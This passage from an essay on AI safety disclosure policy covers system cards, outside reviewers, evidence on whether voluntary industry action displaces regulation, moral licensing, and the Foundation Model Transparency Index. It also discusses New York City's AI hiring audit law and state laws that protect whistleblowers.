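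Haddon-Cave and Greenblatt seem to disagree about who should write these documents. Haddon-Cave wanted to bring the work in-house, while Greenblatt would ideally give it to outsiders with no financial ties to the company and as much access as employees have. But they were dealing with different problems. The Nimrod's consultants knew too little about the aircraft in service, whereas an AI company's staff know a great deal about its models but often own its shares. Greenblatt isn't sure outsiders would do much better than the staff of companies with strong safety teams, though he thinks it is easier to criticise a company for turning away a named reviewer than for how it picks an internal team.

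### When an industry acts first

Even an accurate document could weaken the demand for rules if people took it as a sign that the industry was handling the problem. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this idea on voters, environmental activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They asked participants how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described voluntary action that companies might take and asked again. The voluntary action was either ambitious (packaging with 70% recycled content) or modest (30%), and either all the companies in the industry or only half took part.

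Support for strict rules fell in all three groups, and it fell most when the whole industry took part. In simulations of the possible political effects (Malhotra 2019), supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases without voluntary action, 16% with a modest effort by the whole industry, and 4% with an ambitious one. An industry trying to avoid a ban could therefore get about four-fifths of the effect from a modest effort.

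The simulations make the effect look larger than the change in people's views, because they count which side wins. If support for a ban falls from 52% to 48%, only four people in a hundred have changed their minds, but the ban goes from winning to losing. The researchers also asked people the same question before and after describing the voluntary effort, so some may have guessed that they were supposed to change their answer.

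Later experiments found much less displacement. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two preregistered studies with more than 2,800 Americans, using real corporate publicity and real proposed laws. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) One study was about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and a bottle deposit law. The other was about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from certain insecticides, a little-known issue they chose because opinions on it should be easy to shift.

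| Test | Change in support for regulation |
| --- | --- |
| Coca-Cola's plastic pledges | No significant effect |
| Walmart's insecticide policy, comparing separate groups | About +3 points out of 100 |
| Walmart's insecticide policy, asking the same people twice | About +5 points |
| Repeat of the 2018 test with a whole industry, all participants | No significant effect |
| The same repeat, only participants who passed a check on the information | Fall of less than 2 points, marginally significant |

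The Walmart study suggests why the effects are so small. People who read about the company's efforts thought it was less likely to oppose new rules, a belief associated with more support for those rules. But they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support. The two tendencies largely offset each other.

The Coca-Cola and Walmart results are consistent with the earlier study, which also found that voluntary action works best when the whole industry joins in. The failed replication contradicts that study, and it is good evidence that voluntary action does not easily reduce public support for regulation. But Kim and colleagues tested only ordinary people, while regulators and activists are the people most likely to read a system card. They acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts help a company when it lobbies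 regulators or deals with activists.

These experiments also don't fit voluntary AI disclosure well. Using more recycled plastic reduces the problem a little, whereas publishing a system card only describes it, and the description may be alarming. The White House accord of September 2026 is a closer match because it is broad and fairly shallow, like the commitments that did so well in the simulations. Nothing Congress has done so far shows that the accord has displaced regulation, though December's bills might have been even stricter without it.

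A disclosure law may also take the place of a tougher law. A California legislator who voted for SB 53 can tell voters that the state has dealt with AI risk, although the law mainly requires developers to publish what several already published. But the governor had already vetoed the tougher SB 1047, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law. Some companies already published safety frameworks, which probably made SB 53 easier to pass because they could hardly call the requirement impossible. Illinois then went further by adding audits, which looks more like one rule leading to another than like displacement.

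### Disclosure as a licence

Publishing a risk may also change how the company behaves. Moral licensing is the tendency to feel freer to do something questionable after doing something virtuous. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found a version of this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had seen the jar up close gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the guessers were told of this conflict of interest, the advisers exaggerated more, by about $4 a jar. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than people who had not been told of the conflict.

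The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or they may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. Similarly, an AI developer that has published a model's fault might feel that customers who use the model anyway have accepted the risk. Customers would know that the company had a motive to play down the fault but, like the guessers, would not know how much to adjust for it.

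In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. So disclosure seems to do harm mainly when the person disclosing can't or won't remove the problem. A developer can usually fix a fault that makes its model leak customers' data, but it can't easily stop profiting from the models it evaluates. Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing a system card makes a company's staff more careless.

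### Why a company might stop looking

The worry about silence is easier to state precisely. Suppose that a safety test costs c and has a chance q of finding a serious fault. Finding the fault early is worth V to the company, because it can fix the problem before an accident. But the company then has to publish the fault, which costs it L in lawsuits, lost sales and hostile headlines. If it doesn't run the test, there is still a chance r that someone else will expose the fault. The test pays for itself only if

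q × (V − (1 − r) × L) > c

In an invented example, a test costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a fault, and finding the fault early is worth $5 million to the company. If the company can keep the result private, the test has an expected value of $500,000, which is more than it costs, so the company runs it. If the company must publish the fault at a cost of $4 million, and nobody else would ever find it, the expected value falls to $100,000. The company then skips the test, and the duty to publish has made the model less safe. But if there is a 50% chance that an outsider will expose the fault anyway, the expected value rises to $300,000 and the test is worth running.

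A company that can test and keep the result to itself gets the benefit of testing without the drawbacks of publishing, which makes redaction and vague wording tempting. Greenblatt warns that managers who fear what an outside reviewer might publish may also share less with their own staff.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led to lawsuits and a Senate inquiry. So far, this hasn't stopped companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported more in September 2026. But the first lawsuit came at the end of that month, so the companies made most of those disclosures before they could see how serious the consequences would be for OpenAI. System cards and incident reports from 2027 will better show whether those consequences discourage disclosure.

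### Three years of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest record of how much AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that disclosure rose and then fell.

| Edition | Average score | Where the information came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 37 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 58 | Reports that companies submitted, including facts they had never published |
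| 2025 | 40 | Company reports, or the researchers' own searches for six of 13 companies; revised questions |

Changes in method explain much of both shifts in the scores. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to fill in a report, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. It is somewhat encouraging that a request from a university team was enough to prompt this. In 2025 some companies, including Anthropic, didn't submit a report, and companies that prepared their own scored considerably higher than those that didn't.

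Some of the fall is real, though. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores dropped between 2024 and 2025: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost, so the decline was concentrated at those two companies and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI. In 2025 even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it had used for training.

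This evidence does not show that companies disclosed less because someone had punished them for candour. Because the scores range from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, the researchers think they mostly reflect how much each company prioritises transparency. Five of the largest developers have middling scores, which suggests that they want to avoid an embarrassing score but see no benefit in a high one.

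Training data was among the topics companies were most secretive about, and disclosing it carries an obvious legal risk. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, so a developer that lists the books it trained on may be giving evidence to copyright holders who sue it. Companies were more open about tests of abilities and risks, though they often described their methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests. If fear of lawsuits explains that difference, the lawsuits over the break-in could make companies as guarded about safety incidents as they are about data.

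### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to compel disclosure about AI since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote. They must have these tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates.

Few employers have published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours over more than a year and found 116 audits, published in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies had one, although almost all of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The city kept no central collection. Some employers or auditors posted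 each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered has nothing to publish. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

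The audits that did appear look reassuring. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that a tool selects divided by the same share for the group it selects most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. In one early collection of 13 reports, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8.

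That could mean the tools are fair, but selective publication would produce the same result. If 60 of 100 audits have good results, and employers publish all 60 but only four of the other 40, then 94% of the published audits are good. Missing data can also hide a problem. In the example above, if another 20 women had left the question about sex blank and none of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for applicants like these.

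Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. That is a success only if the tools were worse than the people who replaced them, which nobody knows without audits.

The law failed at least as much because of weak enforcement as because of fear of publicity. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible agency handled complaints and checked compliance. The agency has since gained a more combative commissioner, a larger budget and more staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to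 list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. If many more audits appear in 2027, that would suggest that employers had mostly been waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law.

### Duties, reviewers and whistleblowers

The state laws on advanced AI avoid the New York City law's worst weakness. They cover developers that use more than a fixed amount of computing power, and there are so few of these that a failure to publish would be easy to notice. A missing test is much harder to notice, because each company writes its own safety framework and so largely decides what to look for. A duty to publish results doesn't make a company run a test it would prefer to avoid.

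Lawmakers have also tried to make candour less risky. California's good-faith exemption and its confidential incident reports both reduce L in the formula. Confidentiality probably leads to more incidents being reported, but it helps the direct route at the expense of the public one.

Outside reviewers raise r, the chance that a fault becomes public anyway. If they can run their own tests, they can raise it even for faults the company never looked for. Greenblatt also proposes that they check a company's redactions against a published policy and announce whether the cuts remove important evidence of risk. This would have helped readers of OpenAI's report on the break-in. The researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate had far less access than he proposes, and companies choose most such reviewers themselves.

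Whistleblowers also raise r, but only for faults that someone inside the company already knows about. California's law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they take a serious concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists among those recipients. This protection makes it riskier to bury a bad result, but it may also encourage a cautious company to avoid tests that could produce one.

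The remaining option is to regulate the testing itself. The Illinois audits will help only if a company's own framework is demanding. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so a developer could no longer avoid a bad result by not testing for it.
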